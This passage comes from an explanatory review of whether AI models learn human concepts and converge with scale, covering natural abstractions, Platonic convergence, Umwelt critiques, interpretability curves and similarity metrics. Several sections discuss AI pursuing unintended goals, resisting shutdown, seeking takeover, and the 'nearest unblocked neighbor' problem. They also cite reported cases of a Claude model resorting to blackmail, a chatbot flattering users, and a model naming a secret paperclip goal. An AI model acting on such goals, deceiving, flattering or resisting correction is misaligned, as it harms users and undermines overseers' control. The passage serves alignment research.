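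This requires data good enough to lead the model to human values but too poor for it to learn how the ratings were produced. Wentworth concedes that there may be no such range of data quality. He also expects most training objectives to fall outside it, and relies on developers to try many and keep the ones that seem to work. He thinks the main danger is that this selects for models that only appear to do what people want.

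His estimates, from August 2020, are fairly pessimistic:

| Claim | Wentworth's probability |
|---|---|
| A broad class of systems trained to predict will contain a simple representation of human values | about 70% |
| If they do, further training will lead a model to pursue those values | 10–20% |
| The whole path works in the short term | about 10% |
| The whole path works in the long term | perhaps half that |

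Wentworth is fairly confident that the right concept will be in the model, but much less confident in the second step, that training will make it the goal. A more capable model might also be better at working out how the ratings came about. In that case, scale would improve the model's concept of human values but remove the chance for training to make it the goal. The commenter who stressed built-in expectations thought even 10% was much too high.

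Wentworth later said that nearly everyone he had talked to about the essay missed the distinction between human values and the inputs to those values, and that he had explained it badly. He is confident that the inputs are natural abstractions. People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly anyone cares about quantum fields or random collections of atoms. He has since put the probability that both this claim and the general hypothesis are true at 85% or more, and says that his original 70% was also for both. He is agnostic about whether human values themselves are a natural abstraction, because they vary much more between cultures than the concept of a tree does. He guesses that niceness and cooperation are better candidates, though perhaps only in a world populated mainly by humans.

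The distinction considerably weakens the case for alignment by default. If only the inputs are natural, a model will have the concepts in which people's goals are expressed, but the training data still has to determine which of them matter and how much. In the furniture shop example, the size of a home and the size of a budget are both ordinary concepts, so the assistant could easily build either the intended rule or the over-broad one from natural abstractions. The hypothesis makes bizarre goals less likely, such as one that depends on an arbitrary set of pixels, but it gives little help in choosing between two sensible concepts that fit the same examples.

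A model might learn human values as a concept anyway, because it has to predict humans. An alien with no interest in us would never think of the exact shape of the human body, but one that lived among us would soon need a shorthand for it. A model trained on human text is like the alien living among us, and it probably learns how people use the phrase "human values". But people use the phrase in contradictory ways, as the same commenter points out. An AI that pursued human values as the average YouTube video describes them might display virtue often but do little good.

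### Objections to the formal program

The main critique came in March 2023 from three researchers who had turned some of Wentworth's proof sketches into full proofs. They agreed that it matters a great deal whether AI systems learn human concepts, but doubted that the mathematics had brought anyone much closer to an answer.

One of their objections is that the definitions depend on how we divide the world into variables. Imagine two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. If the variables are the two positions, either one is enough to tell which side both particles are on, so that information is redundant. But if we instead use the particles' center of mass and the distance between them, the redundancy may disappear. Wentworth replies that physics gives us strong reason to prefer one division, because objects directly affect only what is near them, and that variables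 combining distant places make little sense. The critics remain skeptical, since physicists use centers of mass all the time.

The 2025 theorem doesn't settle this dispute, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to split what they see into *X*₁ and *X*₂. This assumption may often hold for a person and a language model, for example when both read the same two paragraphs. It is less obvious that it holds for a system that takes in protein sequences or radar signals.

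The critics also object that information theory ignores how much computation it takes to extract information. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but it is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. Similarly, Bob's latent could fully determine Alice's even though no feasible computation derives hers from his. This is probably the most serious gap for AI safety, where the goal is to find a concept inside a real network. Wentworth accepted the objection and said he was already working mainly on this problem.

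Wentworth also accepted that his early theorems concerned infinite distances, whereas useful abstractions are local. The speed of a spinning gear, for example, matters to someone standing beside it but not to someone in another galaxy. The newer theorem clearly improves on the early ones here because it applies to two ordinary observations and gives explicit error bounds. The critics' complaint about the lack of major experiments is harder to answer. Wentworth had developed the theory to test the hypothesis, but had run only simple checks on small image networks. He replied that he was trying to find the right concepts quickly, not yet to produce defensible results.

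Another limit is that Wentworth and Lorell assume Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, though they allow small errors in mediation and redundancy. Separately trained models never agree exactly, and Nielsen and colleagues showed that models whose predictions differ only slightly can have very different representations. Alice and Bob may disagree about everything else, so the theorem can still apply to an AI that knows far more than we do. But it doesn't cover the parts of the world that the AI predicts better than people do, and those parts should expand as models become more capable.

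The theorem also does not yet cover most of the concepts that a goal would involve. According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, everyday concepts such as cars and trees probably require structures built from several natural latents, which Wentworth and Lorell were still trying to work out.

Even a complete theory of shared concepts would not settle what a model does with them. Wentworth and Lorell write that an AI has to "wire its own goals" into the concepts people use, and that keeping track of those concepts isn't enough. A con artist, for example, can understand very well what the victim wants without sharing that goal. The hypothesis is therefore compatible even with the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that capable models will pursue goals nobody intended.

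## The view that models agree only in part, because of shared data

The previous two views explain agreement between models by the structure of the world. A third view explains it by what today's models have in common, mostly human-made training data but also similar designs and tasks. If so, models should agree only where their data, designs and tasks overlap, and scale alone won't remove the remaining differences.

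### Each learner's slice of the world

In the early twentieth century the biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word Umwelt for the part of the world that an animal can perceive and use. A tick's Umwelt is largely differences in warmth, and a bat's is largely echoes. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, including Alexei Efros, the critic who brought up art museums, apply the idea to neural networks in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026). They also cite Wittgenstein's remark that we couldn't understand a lion even if it could talk, because its goals and instincts are so unlike ours.

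*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. No learner can keep every distinction. For example, we would need a brain about ten times larger to process everything we see as sharply as the center of our gaze. The learner's senses and tasks determine which distinctions are worth keeping. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers but can't see red. A network that learns to tell dog breeds apart picks up different details from one that learns to find tumors, though neither is a better model of the world.

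Some distinctions are useful to almost any learner. Animals that rely on sight, echoes or whiskers receive very different information, but they can all detect a solid object in their way. Bosch and colleagues therefore expect partial agreement, in which some learners share some representations.

Wentworth also argues from limited capacity, but he thinks the world determines which information is worth keeping. Bosch and colleagues think that depends on what the learner is trying to do. The two positions are compatible for concepts like "tree", which serve many purposes, but they differ on finer distinctions.

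Koepke and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car and its caption. In a small collection, a vision model and a language model may both pick the same item as the closest match because nothing else is similar. In a collection of millions, the vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while the language model might pick a caption about the same make of car. Both matches are sensible. Both models group cars together, but they differ in which cars they place closest to each other.

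Part of the difference between image and text models could come from missing information. Few captions mention a car's pose, for example, and Huh and colleagues accept this limit. According to the Umwelt argument, models would organize even the same information differently. Koepke and colleagues report that longer captions narrow the gap between image and text models but don't close it. EPFL's *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* finds that after a correction for model size, models still agree on close neighbors but mostly not on the overall layout. However, Shi and colleagues show that the correction can cause this loss of agreement.

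The two sides also disagree about how to interpret the remaining differences between models. In the Anna Karenina scenario, these differences are each model's own mistakes. Bosch and colleagues reply that many differences are systematic, and that among animals they are often useful adaptations. The evidence is strong for animals but weaker for AI, since two chatbots have much more similar "senses" and tasks than a bee and a bat do. Their best-known example from neural networks is that many vision models recognize objects by texture, while people rely on shape. That could be a real difference in Umwelt or a shortcut that better models will drop.

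Bosch and colleagues doubt that scale would erase such differences, because a bee with a bigger brain and more data still wouldn't see the world as we do. But a general-purpose AI model isn't much like a bee, since its developers train it on nearly everything they can find. Bosch and colleagues concede that a large enough model might combine every Umwelt, but they predict that it would then need some way to select what is relevant, and that only parts of it would resemble any one learner.

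### Agreement inherited from people

Bosch and colleagues suggest that current models agree because they share a human-centric Umwelt, even if learners with different Umwelten would differ. Vision models, for example, learn from photographs that people took of places people go, often labeled with categories that people have named.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) extends the point to the instruments that record the data. Ordinary cameras record light with wavelengths of about 380 to 780 nanometers, the range human eyes detect. People usually hold them near eye level, and image compression discards details that viewers rarely notice. Audio equipment records the frequencies we can hear.

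This weakens what Huh and colleagues consider their most telling evidence, the agreement between vision and language models. If one person photographs a dog and another describes it, the photograph and the description have different formats, but both record what a person noticed. Ramidi and Scharp think this explains the shared structure. Things that people experience together, such as mountains and trails, appear together in their pictures and their sentences, so both kinds of model learn similar patterns.

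*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) favors the Platonic view but acknowledges that the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo models learn from overlapping collections of web pages, code, books and Wikipedia. It describes separating the effects of shared data from those of shared world structure as an open problem.

Some of the agreement may not come from data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models scored 0.864 on a common measure of representational similarity when their parameters were random, but only 0.612 after training. The paper concludes that the transformer design makes models similar from the start and that training makes them less so. The measure may instead be poor at detecting shared concepts, since random networks have none. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large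 Language Models* (2026) also found that a model's type of architecture predicted similarity better than its developer or data source did, but it tested only three models of one type and one of another.

If the shared-data explanation is right, models can still learn about reality, because their data records human experience, and people's experience of mountains, for example, depends on mountains. The dispute is over whether the human slant in the data disappears as models improve or is part of what they converge on.

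### Shared, growing and accurate

Ramidi and Scharp accept that models share structure, but object that Huh and colleagues conflate several claims. The three most relevant here are that shared structure exists, that it is growing, and that it is accurate. Growth and accuracy both require that some shared structure exists, but neither implies the other. Models could increasingly agree on a popular myth because it is common in their training data. They could also share an accurate map of colors that hasn't changed in years.

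The paper argues only that shared structure exists. It takes no position on whether that structure is accurate or whether agreement between models is growing, though it grants that Huh and colleagues provide considerable evidence of growth. It also points out that the three pressures they propose (more tasks, larger models and a preference for simple solutions) explain why agreement would increase, but not why models agree in the first place.

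Ramidi and Scharp reject a stronger claim, that the shared structure captures reality at its most fundamental level. In both English and Portuguese models, the word for "dragon" is close to the words for "serpent" and "monster", and pictures of dragons are close to pictures of serpents and monsters. Real dragons can't explain this, because there are none. Huh and colleagues could answer that stories about dragons are real events, which leave traces in text and pictures. But if reality includes everything people write, it is hard to tell whether models are converging on reality or on human culture.

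The same issue arises for moral words. Ramidi and Scharp note that many philosophers deny that "good" and "ought" describe anything in the world. If those philosophers are right, even a perfect model of reality needn't contain our concept of goodness, except as a fact about how people talk. Models would have to learn it from human data. The shared-data view is fairly encouraging here, because it gives a reason to expect human concepts in models trained on human writing. That reason would be weaker for a model that learned mostly from simulations or from its own trial and error.

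### Observations that would separate the explanations

Further comparisons between current models can't show whether they agree because they were trained on similar data or because they learned about the same reality, since both explanations predict agreement. Testing between the explanations requires cases where they predict different results.

| Comparison | If models converge on reality | If they agree because of shared human data |
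|---|---|---|
| Two transformers trained on overlapping web text | They agree | They agree |
| A model of bat echoes and a model of human text, covering the same places | Agreement rises with scale, up to the limit of the information they share | Agreement stays limited to broad categories, such as solid objects |
| Differences that remain between strong models | They look like random errors and shrink | They follow the models' data and tasks, and persist |

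Bosch and colleagues call for tests of the second kind, using data such as smells and echoes and a wider range of architectures and training objectives. Ramidi and Scharp suggest comparing models trained on data from separate cultures, and comparing brain recordings from other primates with models trained on human text and images. Agreement across cultures would show that the concepts aren't specific to one culture, but they could still be specific to humans.

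Ramidi and Scharp also propose tests using simulated worlds. Researchers would generate pictures, sounds and text from one virtual world, train a separate model on each, and check whether the models recover the factors that the simulation uses. They could then add noise to one kind of data, or remove some of it, and see when the models stop agreeing. This is probably the cleanest test, because researchers would know the right answer. But a person would have chosen the factors, so success wouldn't show that the real world has a single best description.

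Even a positive result would depend on how researchers measured agreement. One measure is whether two networks work when stitched together, but they can pass this test without representing the same things. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* reports that networks trained on very different inputs, including clustered noise, could be stitched to networks trained on ordinary photographs. By this test, a network that identifies birds by their songs could count as equivalent to one that sorts pictures.

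### Same picture, different insides

Two networks can produce the same outputs for every possible input yet have very different representations. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, show this with a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and the software produced altered offspring for the next round. A small network generated each picture by taking a pixel's position and returning its color.

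Kumar and colleagues then took a network with the same architecture, gave it random starting parameters and trained it by stochastic gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical. Because the networks take only pixel positions as input, each neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture, which makes the internal differences easy to see.

In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's 12 layers before the output are a disorderly patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the end. Changing a single parameter can open the skull's mouth or make it wink in the bred network, but distorts the whole picture in the trained one.

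Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled because things that should be independent interfere with one another. They hypothesize that ordinary training tends to produce such representations, and that scale may not fix them. They attribute the problem to the order of learning. The skull's ancestors became symmetric long before they looked like a face, so later changes built on that symmetry, whereas gradient descent trained the network on the finished picture from the start.

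If large models are fractured, a trained behavior might attach to only one piece of a concept. The furniture assistant might have one mechanism for small flats and another for small boats, and overlook a customer who lives on a houseboat. Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-3, a 2020 language model. GPT-3 added pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but failed every time with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese.

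However, a network that draws one skull is a very small example, and Kumar and colleagues call it a "toy domain". Its training didn't reward it for treating symmetry as a general fact about skulls. Learning symmetry once might be easier for a network that had to draw trillions of different skulls, and Kumar and colleagues accept that this could happen. GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake, but its answers alone don't show whether it unified its ways of adding or learned enough separate ones to cover the cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku has shared features for smallness in three languages, which is evidence that large models do unify some concepts.

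The comparison is also only limited evidence about whether models converge, because it compares a bred network with a trained one. Two networks that both learned by gradient descent might be fractured in much the same way. The comparison is better evidence against the assumption that good performance requires well-organized concepts.

Later work suggests that fracture depends on how a network is built and trained. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organized solutions to the Picbreeder task, but only within a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), AI models bred a skull in place of the visitors. Its network responded to changes more smoothly than the trained network, but had no separate controls for features such as the mouth.

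Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, improved gradient descent itself by adding a second network to compress the first network's internal activity, and penalizing the first for activity that doesn't compress well. This produced tidier representations of a butterfly picture. With the same method, a small transformer learned to solve unfamiliar division problems in modular arithmetic in about a twelfth of the usual training steps. The researchers acknowledge Nick Cammarata's recent argument that representations are easier to understand than researchers had thought, but respond that describing a representation is different from judging its quality. Nobody in this line of work has yet shown how fractured a large language model's representations are.

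Better-organized representations wouldn't guarantee that models agree. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) gives the example of a network that sees the V-shaped function *y* = |*x*| only between −1 and 1. A repeating triangle wave fits the same data perfectly. Both functions are tidy and capture a real regularity, but at *x* = 1.5 the V gives 1.5 and the wave gives 0.5. Lehman and Stanley write that the better choice may depend on what the experimenter intended, and more data between −1 and 1 wouldn't reveal that.

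## The view that capable models will pursue unintended or alien concepts

Some writers on AI risk expect capable models to acquire unintended goals by learning a familiar but wrong concept, much as Lehman and Stanley's network could learn the triangle wave. Others expect models to develop concepts so unlike ours that none of them corresponds to the intended goal.

The furniture shop assistant's overly broad rule uses a familiar concept. Its concept would be alien if it instead sorted customers by some quantity that nobody has a word for and that happened to match "small home" throughout training. The same people often hold both worries, but different evidence counts against each.

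### Concepts that don't translate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the starkest statement of the worry that AI will think in alien concepts in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 33, he calls AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and denies that it builds its thoughts from our concepts. He uses GPT-3 as an example, saying its internal activity would probably make little sense to people even if they could see past the raw numbers. He gives no argument in that item, but he gives part of one in item 32, where he says that words trace only the surface of human thought, so a model trained on text does not copy the machinery underneath.

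Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, guesses that most of their disagreement comes from Yudkowsky's rejection of natural abstraction. He gives Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being right about this, and thinks a 99% chance of doom would then be reasonable. An AI can pursue only goals it can express in its own internal terms. If "human" has no faithful translation into those terms, even an AI whose goal is to keep humans around will protect something else, and might replace us with things that fit its category and use fewer resources. An AI meant to follow instructions would fail too, because it couldn't represent what the words mean. Wentworth expects these mismatches to become fatal once an AI far more powerful than people pursues its own version of a goal hard enough.

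If natural abstraction fails, he expects that a translation will still exist, and he considers it an oversimplification to say there would be none. But he expects the translation to be very long, so training would need great precision to select it. A concept that takes 20 bits to specify is one of about a million candidates of that length, while one that takes 1,000 bits is one of about 10³⁰¹.

Yudkowsky's reply, in a comment on Wentworth's post, is more moderate than item 33. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts about action, and the largest in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. One example is "easy to understand". An AI that experiences nothing like effort might lack that concept and instead sort problems by which of its methods work on them. Yudkowsky argues that human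 values and corrigibility (the willingness to accept correction and shutdown) are both heavily reflective, which would make the concepts that matter most for safety the least likely to match.

Another commenter replied that a concept of human values would still help an AI predict people, much as knowing the right answer to a math problem helps predict students' mistakes. But the commenter saw little reason to expect the AI to adopt those values.

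An extreme thought experiment shows how an AI could make good predictions without using human concepts. The AI models everything, including people, as quantum fields. Developers train it to match a philosopher's moral judgments, and it does so perfectly by computing how the matter in the philosopher's body will move. They then deploy it without the philosopher present. The AI may have learned to predict the sound waves in one region of air, or the contents of one computer's memory. These matched the philosopher's judgments during training, but now they match nothing that anyone cares about, and no training signal remains to correct the AI.

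No real learner could build such a model, just as none could simulate a forest molecule by molecule. Even the imaginary AI would have to extract people's opinions from its physics repeatedly to predict what they write, so it might still develop a compact concept of an opinion. An AI with ordinary concepts can also go wrong when feedback stops, so the example doesn't depend entirely on alien concepts.

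### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI and now works at Anthropic, conjectured that as models get stronger, their concepts become more human for a while and then less so. Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, describes this as a curve of how easy models are to understand against how strong they are.

| Model | Its concepts | How easy it is to understand |
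|---|---|---|
| Very simple, such as a linear regression | A few coefficients | Easy |
| More complex but still weak | Confused, because the model lacks the capacity for the full concepts | Hard |
| Around human level | Crisp and similar to ours | Easier |
| Well beyond human level | Crisp but increasingly alien | Harder again |

The curve is about capability, so scale matters only as far as it makes models more capable. Olah endorsed the summary in a comment on Hubinger's post. He explained the final decline by saying that he expects abstractions that would be extremely useful to anyone who mastered them, but that take more and more effort to understand. This is a much milder claim than item 33, since people could still learn such concepts with effort. Hubinger suspects that the decline only reflects the limits of an unaided human, and that an overseer with AI help might keep up.

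There was little evidence that models become easier to interpret as they become more capable. Olah had found InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet from 2012. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post later, objected that nobody knew how these networks built their apparently human concepts. A wide enough search for images that strongly activate a neuron also turns up bizarre pictures that don't resemble anything recognizable. Filan added that a system's concepts can be simple but hard to find from outside, as neuroscientists know from studying brains.

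A later experiment found that scale did not make image models easier to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine models with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, some trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. For each of 767 units, participants saw images that activated it strongly and images that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images activated it more. With real photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. No model beat GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and the newest designs did slightly worse.

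This is evidence against the idea that single units become clearer with scale. It is weaker evidence about concepts, because superposition can spread a concept over many units. The largest of these models was also tiny by current standards.

More recent work on language models suggests the opposite. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) made interpretability part of the training objective and varied training compute by a factor of about a thousand. As compute increased, the models' representations became more disentangled and closer to human-understandable concepts. This suggests that larger models can use human concepts when developers train them to be interpretable, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would have the same effect. Neither experiment tests the decline that Olah expects beyond human level.

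### A familiar concept, but the wrong one

Yudkowsky guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about whether current training methods can point an AI at any intended goal, even one that translates easily. Wentworth doubted this, because he doesn't expect those methods to do so reliably either. They agree, then, that shared concepts wouldn't be enough. The argument goes roughly like this:

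1. As models grow, they acquire more abstract concepts, including the ones their trainers have in mind.
2. Training ties behavior to concepts that predict reward well and are easy for the model to use.
3. The intended concept therefore becomes easier to reach.
4. The same growth supplies rival concepts that are just as easy to use and fit the training data at least as well.
5. Growth in abstraction therefore doesn't, by itself, help the intended concept beat these rivals.
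6. A model that learns an abstract rival will apply it competently in many new situations.

The argument turns on step 4. To see why, consider an idealized learner that starts out favoring rules with short descriptions, so that each extra bit halves a rule's weight. It assumes that 1% of its training labels are wrong, so each label that fits one rule and not another shifts the odds between them by a factor of 99. Here are some invented description lengths for the furniture shop's rules:

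| Rule | Bits in a small model | Bits in a large model |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: the word "small" appears | 5 | 5 |
| Intended: the home is small | 1,000 | 20 |
| Over-broad: something about the customer is small | 1,010 | 30 |

The small model needs about 150 examples of French customers with small flats before it favors the intended rule over the narrow one, while the large model needs only three. But in both models the intended rule is 10 bits shorter than the over-broad one, so the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favor of the intended rule regardless of scale. If the shop's staff twice recommend the compact range by mistake to thrifty customers with large flats, the odds become nearly 10 to 1 in favor of the over-broad rule, because it predicts those labels.

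If the large model had instead shortened the over-broad rule only to 100 bits, it would take 13 such mistakes to favor that rule over the intended concept. Scale would then favor the intended concept, as someone who thinks that concept is unusually natural might expect. Real training doesn't follow this formula, but the result should still depend on how much easier the intended concept becomes relative to its rivals.

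*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives reasons to expect unintended goals to compete strongly with intended ones. A model might learn to pursue persuading its raters, the reward signal itself, or something that helps with many tasks, such as acquiring resources. Broader goals may also be simpler, since "follow instructions" has fewer conditions than "follow instructions in English". A preference for simpler goals could explain why InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. The same preference would favor an overly broad rule over an intended one with more conditions.

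The paper also cites evidence that larger models can be more likely to follow a concept that competes with the intended one. When a prompt contains examples with consistently false labels, smaller language models often ignore the pattern, while larger ones pick it up and produce more falsehoods. These models learned the pattern from a prompt, so the finding is only suggestive evidence about goals learned in training.

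Yudkowsky gives a reason in his list why models could converge in their beliefs without converging on good goals. He thinks factual questions have something like a single answer. A model with a false belief makes bad predictions, and training corrects the belief. But a wrong goal that works on every training case produces no errors to correct. His main evidence is that people use contraception even though natural selection optimized their ancestors for reproduction.

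### Do the concepts have to be exactly right?

In a 2025 essay on how human-like safe AI motivations need to be, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the analogy with evolution fails. Natural selection couldn't make people care about genetic fitness directly, because until recently nobody had the concept. Language models, by contrast, learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean from human text early in training. Carlsmith thinks this makes those concepts more likely to shape a model's motives, though he grants that a model can understand them without caring about them. Models also learn about flattery and ambition from human text, so his argument is stronger against the worry that they will pursue alien concepts than against the worry that they will pursue familiar but unintended ones.

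Carlsmith still finds it plausible that models' motives will turn out to be strange, but his main reply is that strange motives needn't be catastrophic. He accepts that an AI that optimizes the long-term future extremely hard needs almost exactly the right values. But he wants developers to build AIs that follow instructions safely, which mostly requires the AIs to reject certain actions, such as resisting shutdown. An AI that refuses to lie, for example, checks whether the action in front of it is a lie, rather than trying to minimize the number of lies in the world or even the number it will itself tell.

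Such a concept can be somewhat alien and still work if it rules out dangerous actions in the situations the AI actually encounters. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which are useful even though they misclassify some altered pictures that a person would recognize. He also thinks developers can make takeover difficult, so a slight desire for power wouldn't necessarily lead an AI to attempt it.

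Carlsmith concedes that alien motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do in new situations. He also takes seriously the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, in which an AI that wants an outcome but won't take one harmful route finds a similar one instead. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives the example of a model that wants both to be honest and to make money. If its concept of honesty differs even slightly from ours, a wide search for profitable strategies will probably find some that the model counts as honest and we don't. The tolerance for error that Carlsmith relies on therefore shrinks as models get better at finding new strategies. He thinks relying on alien motives to restrain smarter-than-human AI would be extremely dangerous, and wants to move away from it quickly.

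Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, also dispute the evidence for alien motives. Their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book's online appendix lists cases of "alien drives", including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, antisemitic outbursts from the chatbot Grok and a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. Barnett and his co-authors reply that all of this behavior is distinctly human. That seems largely right, but models could still pursue familiar concepts that their developers did not intend. For example, training for helpfulness might select for flattery instead.

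Olah has since co-written *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which describes AI assistants as drawing heavily on human concepts. Marks and colleagues propose that models first learn to simulate the many characters in their training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. When they began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a mention of its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from discussions of AI takeover. They think its training as an assistant is very unlikely to have produced that goal, so the model probably took it from human writing. They leave open whether the underlying model has goals of its own behind the character. This account fits Olah's curve if alien concepts appear only in more capable models.

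### What each worry predicts as models grow

| What to look for | If concepts become alien | If a familiar rival wins |
|---|---|---|
| Features and probes for human concepts | They explain less of the model's behavior | They continue to explain it |
| Typical failures | Strange and hard to describe in advance | Recognizable, such as flattery |
| Effect of more varied training examples | Small, if the intended concept has a very long description | Large, if the examples separate the intended concept from its rivals |

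Growing agreement between models wouldn't settle the matter, since they could converge on alien concepts or on the same familiar mistake. Reassuring results from weaker models are also little evidence about stronger ones, because on Olah's curve models look more human until they start to become alien. Barnett and colleagues object that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is unfalsifiable, and a worry only about models beyond human level is open to the same objection. Yudkowsky's distinction between kinds of concept is easier to test. If he is right, a model's concept of an electron should match ours much better than its concept of "easy to understand" does, and researchers could look for that difference in current models.

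## Do representations of different models grow more alike with scale?

Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly tested the claim that representations converge, and the results depend heavily on how they measure similarity. More capable models tend to be more alike in which inputs they represent as close neighbors, at least in small collections. Researchers dispute whether the overall layouts of these representations also converge. Text and image models match very little on fine distinctions, and the match hasn't improved with better language models.

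### Two similarity scores

To compare two models, researchers run the same *n* inputs through both and look at how each model arranges them. The mutual nearest-neighbor score is the average share of an input's closest neighbors on which the two models agree. Let *A*(*i*) be the *k* inputs closest to input *i* in the first model, and *B*(*i*) the *k* closest in the second. Then

neighbor score = average over all *i* of |*A*(*i*) ∩ *B*(*i*)| / *k*

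The score is 1 if every input has the same neighbors in both models. Two unrelated models get about *k*/(*n* − 1) by luck.

CKA, or centered kernel alignment, uses all pairs of inputs at once. It starts from each model's kernel, the table of dot products between inputs, and shifts the entries so that every row and column averages zero. If *K* and *L* are the two shifted tables,

CKA = Σ *K*(*i*, *j*) *L*(*i*, *j*) / √[Σ *K*(*i*, *j*)² × Σ *L*(*i*, *j*)²]

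where each sum runs over all pairs. CKA is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other.

Suppose three toy models represent each of six words by a single number, so that the distance between two words is just the gap between their numbers:

| Model | dog | wolf | trout | salmon | oak | elm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 11 |

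With *k* = 1, each of the six words has the same nearest neighbor in A and B ("wolf" for "dog", "salmon" for "trout", and so on), so the neighbor score is 1. But B puts the fish at the far end and the trees in the middle. When representations are single numbers, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two rows, which is only 0.26 here.

C has nearly the same layout as A, and their CKA is 0.91. But in C, "wolf" is closest to "trout" and "salmon" is closest to "oak". Only "dog" and "elm" keep the nearest neighbor they had in A, so the neighbor score is 2/6, or 0.33. Two models can therefore look almost identical by CKA but quite different by neighbor score, which explains much of the disagreement in this literature.

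### The 2024 measurements

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports two experiments on this question. In the first, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different architectures, training objectives and datasets. They grouped the models by performance on a standard set of visual tasks and measured the neighbor score within each group. The strong models resembled one another much more closely than the weak ones did.

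In the second experiment, Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models. They gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to the vision models and the images' captions to the language models, then compared the neighbors. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbors matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also matched language models more closely.

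Both experiments ranked models by capability rather than size, so they support convergence with scale only to the extent that bigger models are more capable. The agreement was also modest in absolute terms. Koepke and colleagues repeated the second experiment with OpenLLaMA, a language model with 3 billion parameters, and DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images. With *k* = 10, the two models shared an average of 1.35 of an image's ten nearest neighbors, for a score of 0.135, compared with 0.01 expected by chance.

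### How width and depth inflate the scores

Language models that predict text better are usually also wider (their vectors have more entries) and deeper (they have more layers). Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, showed that greater width and depth can both raise similarity scores, even between models that have nothing in common.

Greater width raises the CKA that two unrelated models would get by chance. If two models assign every input a random vector with many more entries than there are inputs, the vectors within each model are nearly all perpendicular to one another. Every input is then about equally unlike every other input in both models, so the two kernels look almost the same and CKA is high. The EPFL team proves that this chance level grows roughly as *d*/*n*, where *d* is the width and *n* the number of inputs. For pure noise, a more exact formula from Shi and colleagues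 comes to about *d*/(*n* + *d*), so two noise models with vectors of 4,096 entries would get a CKA of about 0.8 on 1,024 inputs. Real models concentrate their activity in far fewer directions, so their chance level is lower. The neighbor score doesn't have this problem, because its chance level, *k*/(*n* − 1), doesn't depend on width.

Depth matters because nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models allow 2,304, so the highest score will usually be higher for the deeper pair by chance alone. The increase is slow, at most proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but it adds to the width effect.

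The EPFL team corrects for both effects by measuring how high the score would be by chance:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one, with the same shuffle at every layer, and again keep the highest score.
3. Repeat step 2 a few hundred times, and find the threshold *τ* that only about 5% of the results exceed.
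4. Rescale the real score to (score − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), or to zero if it is below *τ*.

Suppose a small language model has a CKA of 0.30 with a vision model and a threshold of 0.20, while a large one has a CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.43. The corrected scores are 0.125 and 0.123, so the apparent convergence came entirely from the higher threshold.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same 1,024 images, and correlated the scores with the language models' capability:

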